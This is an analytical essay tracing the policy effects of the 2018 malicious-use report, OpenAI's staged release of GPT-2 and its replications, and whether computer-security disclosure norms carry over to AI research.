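In December 2015, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Greg Brockman qualified this in January 2016, describing openness as a tactic that OpenAI would change if something else did more good. In its Charter, OpenAI made that qualification official and said it expected to publish less of its research.

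The clause is a forecast and commits OpenAI to very little. It doesn't specify which research OpenAI would hold back, who would decide, or whether outsiders could challenge the decision. The report had recommended that anyone who adopted a restrictive practice explain their reasons publicly, but the Charter contains no such promise.

The evidence that the Charter was the report's first policy effect is circumstantial. The Charter does not mention the report. It describes a strategy refined over two years, and OpenAI's announcement in February had already referred to two years of work on internal policy. The Charter and the report probably drew on the same discussions inside OpenAI, and the laboratory might well have written the clause without the Oxford workshop.

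### The United States Congress

Jack Clark took the report's argument to Congress on 18 April 2018, when he testified before a House subcommittee on information technology. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he explained that the technology used to diagnose tumours from X-rays could also train systems to surveil or target individuals. He said traditional controls did not seem to apply to AI because it is software that spreads widely, runs on standard computers and has developers worldwide. Instead, he argued, norms had to change so that developers would look at their work as an attacker would and "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses".

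Clark asked for more dialogue between officials and researchers, offered to help run a workshop in Washington, and attached the Charter to his testimony. He did not ask for any law on publication. He argued that if researchers settled on norms first, legislators could later use them as templates for law.

Clark cited research on bias as evidence that norms work. Researchers had shown that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, and companies had usually changed the systems without waiting for legislation. This is an awkward precedent for withholding research, because outsiders exposed those biases by studying the systems and publishing what they found. The incentives also differ, since the companies had reputations to protect, while a researcher who withholds a dangerous result may lose the credit to a rival.

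The subcommittee's leaders, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, published their conclusions that September in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They cited the malicious-use report only for its threats. They repeated its warning that cyberattacks would become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace, and adopted its division of the subject into digital, physical and political security. Their section on malicious use ends by urging the government to consider possible harms and prepare for them, and contains nothing about what researchers should publish.

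Hurd and Kelly mainly recommended more federal money for research and development. They also urged the Senate to pass a bill opening non-sensitive government data to the public, partly because witnesses had said it would help AI development. They accepted much of the report's account of the dangers but did not take up its doubts about openness.

### The House of Lords

Members of the British House of Lords committee on AI, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, visited Cambridge on 16 November 2017, three months before the report came out. Two of the report's authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, and a colleague briefed them there on how people might misuse AI.

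A House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. Its section on criminal misuse covers some of the same ground as the malicious-use report but does not cite it. On automated spear phishing, for example, it cites written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute. The documented link between the two reports is therefore through people and evidence. The section also refers to the Black Hat survey, but describes the 62% as believing that hackers were already using machine learning, not expecting it within a year.

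During the Cambridge visit, researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence suggested that around 1% of AI research dealt with applications so open to misuse that nobody should publish it. This proposal was much more definite than anything in the 2018 report. The House of Lords committee gave no basis for the figure, and noted that the idea would go against many researchers' preference for openness.

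The committee put the suggestion to two other experts, and both preferred a less strict approach. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, agreed that researchers had a duty to make sure their work did not lend itself to obvious misuse. But he pointed out that 3D printing can produce both illegal guns and major medical advances, and he favoured guidelines over definite rules. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London agreed, and cited the bounties that software companies pay to people who report flaws privately.

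In the end the committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only after applicants had shown that they understood how others might misuse it and had listed the steps they would take to prevent this.

A check at this stage comes while researchers can still easily change the project. However, nobody knows the results yet, so a reviewer cannot judge how dangerous a particular model or piece of code will be, or which parts are safe to release. The condition would also not cover work that companies funded themselves, which included much of the most advanced research. It is closer to the report's recommendation that misuse should influence the choice of projects than to pre-publication risk assessment.

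The committee received the government's response at the end of June (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018), and the Lords debated the committee's report on 19 November (Parallel Parliament, 2018). On the funding condition, the government gave the position of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils. UKRI agreed with the recommendation and recognised that people might misuse AI research, but it did not promise to add a question about misuse to the application form. It said that its peer reviewers already assessed ethical issues, that it applied a more specific framework for responsible research where appropriate, and that these existing processes would take account of concerns about AI.

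## The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, a year after "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" came out, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld its larger versions. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, it can write a page by repeatedly adding a likely next word. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

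GPT-2 wrote more coherently than earlier models. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a researcher typed two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the story by introducing Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a valley with a natural fountain. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

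OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text, and the smallest of four models, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger models. Its staff worried that people would use them to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts and phishing emails. They called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that they were not sure it was right.

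### How the decision was linked to the 2018 report

Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the malicious-use report. Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI between the two publications. Two other co-authors of the report, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. The announcement does not name the report, but it quotes the Charter's sentence about publishing less and points to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with a longer history of debates about what to publish.

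The fullest account of the decision is in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. One of the report's authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap", and that it was easier to say people should work out the right norms than to do something about it.

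According to a senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron, staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018 and asked one another whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some colleagues urged Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good they had become.

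Cameron gave two further reasons that had little to do with how people could misuse GPT-2. The first was symbolic, since OpenAI's policy staff expected much more dangerous models within about five years. They thought the field would not be ready to restrict those models unless somebody began changing its habits early, even if the first attempt looked like a joke. The second was competition from Google, whose researchers had described a related model in January 2019 and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. OpenAI had to speak first if it wanted to shape how people discussed such systems.

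The staged release of GPT-2 was therefore a deliberate trial of the report's ideas, but the report was not its only cause. Shevlane traced the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow, and OpenAI's internal work on publication also predated the report. The trial covered two of the three sharing arrangements the report proposed. OpenAI assessed the risks before publishing and chose a degree of openness to match, and from May it shared the larger models selectively. It did not try the third, central access, until GPT-3 in 2020.

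### The four steps

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the term "staged release", which it defined as releasing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one and its effects before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Largest model anyone could download | Share of full size | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
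| 14 February | 117 million parameters | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | Almost a quarter | Samples of output from all four models |
| 20 August | 774 million | Half | Technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | All | Updated technical report |

OpenAI later corrected its first two figures to 124 million and 355 million, which is why accounts of GPT-2 differ.

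For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model, how soon other groups were likely to publish something similar, evidence of use "in the wild", and demand for beneficial uses. It judged that the 345-million-parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train a comparable model.

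From May, OpenAI also gave selected outside researchers access to the two largest models. Some signed a non-commercial agreement and received a copy, while others could only generate text through a secure interface. Four research groups took part. One at Cornell University studied whether readers believed machine-written news, and one at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. A group at the University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and one at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

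### What OpenAI learned between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the company's own search for misuse. It divides possible attackers by skill and resources, from casual users of online forums to well-funded groups, often backed by governments. OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct evidence that anyone had carried it out. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the participants showed little understanding of machine learning.

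This is reasonable evidence that the small models had not led to widespread amateur abuse. It is much weaker evidence about professionals, who have no reason to announce their plans on a forum, so OpenAI had to rely on what outside experts thought they were likely to do. The monitoring also could not show how people would use the unreleased model, which was the main worry.

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested the models more directly. In the August update, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and selected which ones to show readers, to imitate how a disinformation team would probably work. The 72% therefore reflects the combined work of a model and a human editor. It also measures only whether readers believed an article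 was genuine news, not whether it changed their opinions.

Detecting text written by GPT-2 turned out to be hard. OpenAI thought that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful, but existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s, and did worse when someone had fine-tuned the model by training it further on a particular kind of text. On a website with a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, a detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of those but also wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, the number of false alarms would fall to 990. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgement and information about the accounts behind the posts.

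OpenAI wrote in August that the Cornell results, and similar ones from another group, made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In the same announcement, it released a model half the size of the full one and reported that it had spoken to more than five groups who had already replicated GPT-2.

OpenAI's November decision to release the full model followed more closely from the research. By then, readers in a study by Kreps and McCain had rated the credibility of the models' articles on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. Since the full model was barely more convincing than the largest one already available, OpenAI saw less to gain by withholding it. The Middlebury group had shown that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy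 and jihadist Islamism, but an extremist could do the same with the models already released. A new detector identified the full model's output about 95% of the time, which was not accurate enough to use by itself. Solaiman and colleagues had found no strong evidence of misuse.

Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the November release. OpenAI's public updates do not describe any finding that made it delay a stage of the release. The research may have given its staff the confidence to go ahead, but it is hard to tell whether worse findings would have stopped them, or for how long they could have held back with rival models already online.

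### Grover, Leahy and the Brown students

Staged release could work only if other groups able to build a similar model also held back. The first serious test came in late May 2019, when researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model much like GPT-2 but trained specifically to write fake news. Given a headline and a web address, Grover would write an article to fit. In the team's tests, people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The project had taken about two months.

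The Grover team followed OpenAI in withholding its largest text generator, but published the training code and detectors for machine-written news. It also gave the large model to researchers who emailed to ask for it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. A fraudster with a plausible name and a university address could probably have got through. Zellers thought it was more dangerous to keep such models from researchers, who needed them to develop defences. He borrowed this argument from computer security. The team released the largest Grover in September, reasoning that other big language models were public by then.

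Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, also challenged the staged release. In June he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, using free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000. Leahy suspected that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it more attractive to someone like him.

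Leahy had emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described how Russia had used social media for disinformation when it annexed Crimea. This moved Leahy, but he still intended to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then conceded to him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that a habit of caution would matter a great deal once laboratories had built far more powerful systems. Leahy changed his mind at once because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

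Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's, so his decision not to release it made little practical difference. OpenAI had justified its policy mainly by the harm GPT-2 might do. Leahy found that argument unconvincing even after a private briefing, but the policy's symbolic purpose persuaded him.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica online for anyone to download. It performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and got no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing. They presented the project as a test of staged release, arguing that if two students could copy the model, an attacker could too.

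### Salesforce's release of CTRL

The software company Salesforce went further in September, when its researchers published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Several critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be very useful to propagandists. CTRL was somewhat easier to steer because users could ask for text in a chosen style, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories.

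Salesforce's researchers defended the release, writing that it would help other scientists reproduce their results and develop defences, and that scientists could not be relied on to restrain themselves. They also said they had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, and that those experts drew on values from across society.

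Shevlane found that this review was less thorough than it sounded. The Partnership's staff had supplied questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret publishing in a year's time. Salesforce answered them privately and sent back a summary of its conclusions. The member organisations took no part, and the staff did not recommend release. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce told him they were confidential. The malicious-use report had asked for public explanations of restrictive practices, but this case shows that a decision to publish can be just as hard for outsiders to check as a decision to withhold.

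### Companies that held back

Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, declined to release a larger GPT-2 until OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2, and published the code without the weights. Early in 2020, Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model.

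Not all of them agreed with OpenAI about the danger. AI21 wrote that people overemphasised the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, but that it would follow OpenAI out of respect. An employee of Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to pre-empt OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much. Cameron thought that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Reasons like these can support a delay of a few months, but they might not be enough if a company would lose a lot of money by waiting.

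Companies also had more ways to hold back research than universities. They reviewed papers internally before publication and could in principle block them, and they employed lawyers and policy staff who worried about reputations. A university has little power to stop a student from uploading a model. At a dinner organised by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI in March 2019, researchers and managers discussed whether corporate laboratories should add a check for malicious uses to their internal reviews. They did not agree, but a leader at one major laboratory left intending to look into it.

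Google's researchers withheld the weights of a chatbot in January 2020, partly because of concerns about safety and bias. But its cloud computing team had supplied free computing to Leahy and the Brown students, and had also helped the Grover and CTRL projects. Gokaslan explained that, for a time, Google's specialised chips were the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2, and every published replica advertised them. The team asked the Brown students to release their replica quietly because it did not want headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power.

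The 2018 report had said less about businesses like this, which profit when more people train large models, regardless of how those people use them.

### How much time the policy bought

Shevlane estimated that the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by training one model for more than a month. He and Cohen had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, but mostly on ten separate attempts, the first of which turned out to be the best. Salesforce's researchers estimated $250,000 for GPT-2. The figures probably differ partly because some cover a single successful run and others include the experiments around it.

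Any of these sums would have deterred a bored teenager but not a government, and a criminal gang that expected a good return could have afforded the lower ones. The data was not a great obstacle either, because OpenAI had collected it from public web pages and described how. Leahy, who had never used this type of model before, estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed.

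Shevlane concluded that without the policy, a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable to the full GPT-2 about four to seven months sooner. The Brown replica appeared just over six months after the February announcement and CTRL about a month after that, which fits the upper part of his range.

The estimate applies to people who had to wait for a download, and a group able to train its own model lost much less time. It is also uncertain what would have happened without the staged release. Other laboratories were close behind, and if OpenAI had published nothing, they might have released a similar model without staging it. The secrecy also encouraged some replication, including Leahy's.

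Whether the delay of four to seven months was worthwhile depends on how people used the time. OpenAI's partners produced studies, and Grover's developers built detectors, though their work went against OpenAI's policy as much as it supported it. No website is known to have installed a reliable defence against machine-written text in that time. This hardly mattered for GPT-2, because the feared flood of disinformation did not come. With a more dangerous model, the same delay might have ended before defences were ready.

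### The objections

Many machine learning researchers saw the announcement as a publicity exercise. OpenAI had briefed journalists before most scientists knew about the model, and it was raising money in 2019 as it moved away from being purely a non-profit. One researcher mocked the idea that GPT-2 had become dangerous by lowering the record perplexity on a standard test from 18.3 to 17.48. Perplexity measures roughly how unsure a model is about the next word.

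On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reduced perplexity from 99 to 8.6, but this is weak evidence of how useful a model would be to a propagandist. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen some of its published samples by hand, and it stated how many attempts each had taken. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a researcher in the field thought the paper met the usual standard, since few papers give that information and OpenAI had also published hundreds of unselected samples.

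Shevlane saw a deeper problem behind the accusation of hype: to justify holding a model back, a laboratory has to argue that the model can do something new, and in science that is also a claim for credit. University researchers already resented the attention that company laboratories received. Any laboratory that warns about its own work will be suspected of hype, even if it is sincere.

Other critics thought the policy was futile. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. OpenAI had written in February that it knew some researchers could copy the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. A close replica took six months to appear. This largely supported OpenAI's limited aim of gaining time, but it also supported the critics' broader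 view that the field could not hold such a model back for long.

Researchers at Salesforce and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same facts about cost. The Salesforce team calculated that adapting an existing language model to a new task could cost as little as $3. They argued that efforts to govern a model should not focus on its makers, because so much happens after its release. A member of OpenAI's policy team replied, in effect, that this was the reason to be careful. Few groups can afford the training, so a laboratory that posts the weights for anyone to adapt for $3 gives up its only chance to influence how people use them.

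OpenAI had the stronger argument in this exchange as long as training stayed expensive. But expense was not enough of a barrier for GPT-2, because companies like Google were willing to pay students' training costs.

The complaint that OpenAI had shut out academics was the hardest to answer. Many researchers saw the safety of a language model as a scientific question they were well qualified to study, but most had to wait for each public release like everyone else. Zellers's group applied for access. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered an interface to the second- or third-largest model, but without the weights or any way to change how GPT-2 chose its words. The group needed control over word choice to study text designed to evade detection, so it built Grover. The Brown students had also first hoped to study GPT-2, and made their own version after failing to get it.

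OpenAI's policy staff answered that the biggest unknowns were social. One of them told Shevlane that computer scientists could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use such a model to help topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI was consulting people who studied disinformation. The point about expertise is fair, but it does not explain why only four outside groups took part. OpenAI's own team was stretched. In April 2019 one of its members alarmed Cameron by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good release decisions. Shevlane thought that better access for researchers would have strengthened the policy, partly by removing a motive for copying the model.

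Even people who wrote about machine learning did not all oppose the staged release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter asking for the code, argued that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more heavily on social media for the truth. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, noted in a review of 2019 that people who worked on AI policy were mostly favourable. They welcomed the attempt to start building norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. The review added that the field had not agreed on any firm norms by the end of the year.

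### Later judgements

OpenAI recommended the approach to others. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that the laboratory considered both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and this time it did learn something from the delay. Its staff had been concerned about surveillance and had thought less about people using CLIP to steer image generators, a use that soon became popular.

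Shevlane called the GPT-2 release a partial success. Several laboratories had cooperated although no rule required it, but too many people could build such a model for voluntary restraint to hold. He attributed this partly to the way AI research works. Most of the necessary techniques were already public, researchers gained by publishing, and universities had little control over what their members released.

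Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model like GPT-2 from scratch at around $20 and noted that much larger models were openly available. The low cost five years later does not settle whether a pause of a few months was sensible in 2019, when nobody had yet seen how people would use the model. The caution could still easily look comical in hindsight, as OpenAI's staff had expected.

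In a 2024 retrospective, Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, another AI company, still thought that people who understood a technology could foresee how others would misuse it. But they had a poor record, he wrote, of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harm, which was a serious problem for anyone using a forecast to justify policy in the present. GPT-2 fits that description well, since criminals did start using language models, but years later and with much stronger systems.

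Clark also distanced himself from some proposals for government control, including licences for developing AI and measures that would make large open models harder or more expensive to deploy. He argued that governments seldom give up a power once they have it. That objection applies less to staged release, which was voluntary and which OpenAI ended within nine months. The part of the 2019 announcement that Clark still fully endorsed was its suggestion, little noticed at the time, that governments should systematically monitor how AI spreads and affects society, and measure what the systems can do.

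## Does the comparison with software vulnerabilities hold?

The 2018 report advised AI researchers to learn from computer security, and both sides did so in the argument over GPT-2 a year later. OpenAI used the term "responsible disclosure" to justify withholding its larger models, while several critics cited the security researcher's principle that secrecy is a poor defence. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe then examined whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI research, and concluded that people should not assume they do.

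### How both sides borrowed from computer security

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, found that the comparison supported both sides. He quoted the 2018 report's four recommendations and likened the sudden release of a powerful model to a zero-day, because nobody would have had time to prepare. But he also estimated that an organisation could train its own copy for about $100,000, so withholding the model would delay small organisations much more than a foreign government that wanted to sway an election. The only practical defence he saw was for many people to use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

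Researchers who released similar models were more confident in the comparison. Salesforce defended its release of CTRL in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* by comparing it to information security research. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers compared his team's fake-news generator, Grover, to threat modelling, in which defenders study the attacks an adversary might use. Grover could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, so withholding the generator would also have meant withholding a detector.

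Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, who replicated GPT-2, made the same point. *OpenGPT-2* called large language models the most effective defense then available against machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

In March 2019, EFF rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure." Responsible disclosure always ends in publication, but OpenAI had set no date for publishing, and no vendor could fix believable fake news. EFF thought the weakness was in society, so society had to learn about it.

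### What decides who benefits from a publication

Scholars of international relations already used the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy a weapon such as the machine gun makes attacking compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, which cites the 2018 report, applies the idea to knowledge. The balance for a piece of knowledge depends on whether publishing it helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it.

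A publication makes little difference to attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers who do depend on the publication can use it only if they notice it, understand it, and can supply whatever it leaves out, such as data or computing power. They can sometimes exploit knowledge meant for defence, as when a spammer studies a filter to learn how to get past it.

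The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For GPT-2's weights, it would have included a group that could run a downloaded model but could not afford to train one. The zone is wider for some publications than for others. It includes even very capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and people with almost no skill if a researcher releases a program that does the whole job.

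Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it, and a warning helps little when the danger is already obvious. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. A website's owner can protect all its users by changing one program, but better door locks have to be installed one at a time.

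A dispute from 2003 shows how much it matters whether a solution is easy to spread. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and replace locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing a uranium centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

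Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this argument and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose five laboratories can build the same dangerous tool and all would prefer that nobody release it. If each expects another to publish, each may see little harm in going first, and the tool is released even though none of them wanted it to be.

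The rule prevents that outcome only if every laboratory follows it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, called this the defector problem, in which a group that ignores an agreement to hold back gains an advantage over those that keep it. OpenAI itself did not apply the rule to GPT-2, since in deciding what to release it considered how soon others would replicate the model. The rule seems better suited to a conference or professional body writing a norm than to a single laboratory trying to predict the effect of its own decision.

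Shevlane and Dafoe limited their main analysis to deliberate misuse. They left out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A publication that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still do more good than harm.

### The framework applied to three examples

Shevlane and Dafoe discussed software flaws and machine-written text. AI models that search for software flaws became a pressing case only later, and the answers for them fall between those for the two earlier cases.

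| | A flaw in a photo viewer | Machine-written propaganda | An AI model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some governments would, but many smaller groups would not | Well-funded groups might, but most criminals would have to wait for a release |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, especially if someone publishes a working exploit | Yes, though in 2019 a person still had to guide the model | Yes, if they can pay for computing and check the results |
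| Is there an effective defence? | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | Only in part, through detectors and public scepticism | Yes, a patch for each flaw |
| How cheaply does the defence spread? | Very cheaply, through automatic updates | At high cost, because people have to change their habits | Cheaply for each patch, but there may be too many to write and install quickly |

Computer security's disclosure practices were made for cases like the flaw in the photo viewer. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, and a patch removes it completely, so publishing after the patch is out tends to favour defenders.

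With propaganda, the attacker exploits ordinary human behaviour. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the related example of criminals who telephoned a company in 2019 using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. The deception worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update cannot change. Software might detect a synthetic voice, but a telephone company would have to monitor private calls to use it, and would sometimes mistake real voices for synthetic ones.

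Detectors can also help the people they are meant to catch. When the Grover team removed the articles its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles this way before posting them. Defenders such as Facebook employed many AI researchers and might have developed the relevant methods even if no one had published them.

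A model that finds software flaws fits the comparison more closely, because there is a vendor to warn and a patch will work. But publishing the model lets everybody search many programs at once, while publishing a single flaw gives one vendor something to fix. Even if a laboratory discloses each flaw responsibly, it still has to decide separately whether to release the model.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats the repair of flaws as a queue. If a company's engineers can fix 20 flaws a week, they can keep up with 15 reports a week. If AI raises the number of reports to 60, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows by 40 a week. The paper's mathematical model also assumes that overloaded staff get worse at judging which reports are urgent, that attackers exploit flaws sooner, and that a break-in can spread between connected systems. Under these assumptions, finding flaws faster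 does not by itself make an organisation safer. The organisation also has to repair flaws faster, start with those that attackers are likely to use, and connect its systems less tightly.

Users remain at risk even after a patch is finished, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a study of open-source software in which the median time from patch to disclosure was 36 days. During that time, attackers could read the repaired code while many users did not know they needed to update. AI can speed up this kind of attack. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites an October 2026 publication by Epoch AI, a research organisation, titled "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap".

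Novelty may also matter less here than Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on discoveries suggests. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), even a minor improvement with no scientific novelty can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper, because attackers and defenders have such unequal resources.

Defenders have reasons to want the weights. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a company can run an open-weight model on private code that it could not send to an outside provider. The company still has to pay for computing and for engineers to check the results, and a cheap model may cost more overall than an expensive one if it raises many false alarms.

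Much therefore depends on who gets the model first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) is designed to test this using Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms a model that finds software flaws. It compares vulnerabilities at those firms with vulnerabilities elsewhere, before and after April 2026. Its measures include whether attackers exploited a flaw within 60 or 90 days of its publication, and how long the vendor knew about it before the public did. Because the study tests selective sharing, it cannot establish what would happen if a laboratory published such a model and attackers got it at the same time as defenders.

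### Does openness protect less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They based this on reasoning about how AI misuse usually works rather than on a count of cases. Their main premise is that people who misuse AI often exploit social habits that are hard to change. This premise fits propaganda and voice fraud well but fits automated hacking poorly, because the problem there is how quickly flaws can be repaired.

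Hugh Zhang had already argued that social weaknesses are easier to fix than they look. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. A deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anybody from it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people realised photographs could be altered. Thirty years after Photoshop appeared, Zhang wrote, society was relatively unscathed because everyone knew about it.

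This is a serious reply, but people who learn to doubt fakes may also doubt the truth. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted that people had used claims of fakery to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. Zhang's argument also supports publicising what the model can do more than it supports releasing it. Howard reported that every layperson he had spoken to about GPT-2 was amazed by it, and they had needed only to see what it could write. Zhang himself was willing to accept a short delay in releasing especially dangerous deceptive technologies if the laboratory committed to a date.

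Like Shevlane and Dafoe, EFF held that no vendor could patch society, but it drew nearly the opposite conclusion. EFF argued that withholding the model was pointless because no waiting period would reduce the risk, while Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing does less to protect people when no good defence is available. Both arguments can be correct. If no defence is coming, withholding a model only postpones the harm, and a laboratory has to decide how much the delay is worth.

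The general case against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explained in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* how computer security adopted this view. They conceded that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and outsiders cannot help repair a system they cannot inspect.

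Kerckhoffs was writing about the system that an enemy attacks. His principle applies well to AI systems that screen welfare claims or recommend bail, since outsiders need to find their mistakes. Critics of GPT-2's staged release often argued in the same terms, but the principle applies less well there because OpenAI was withholding something that an attacker might use against the reading public.

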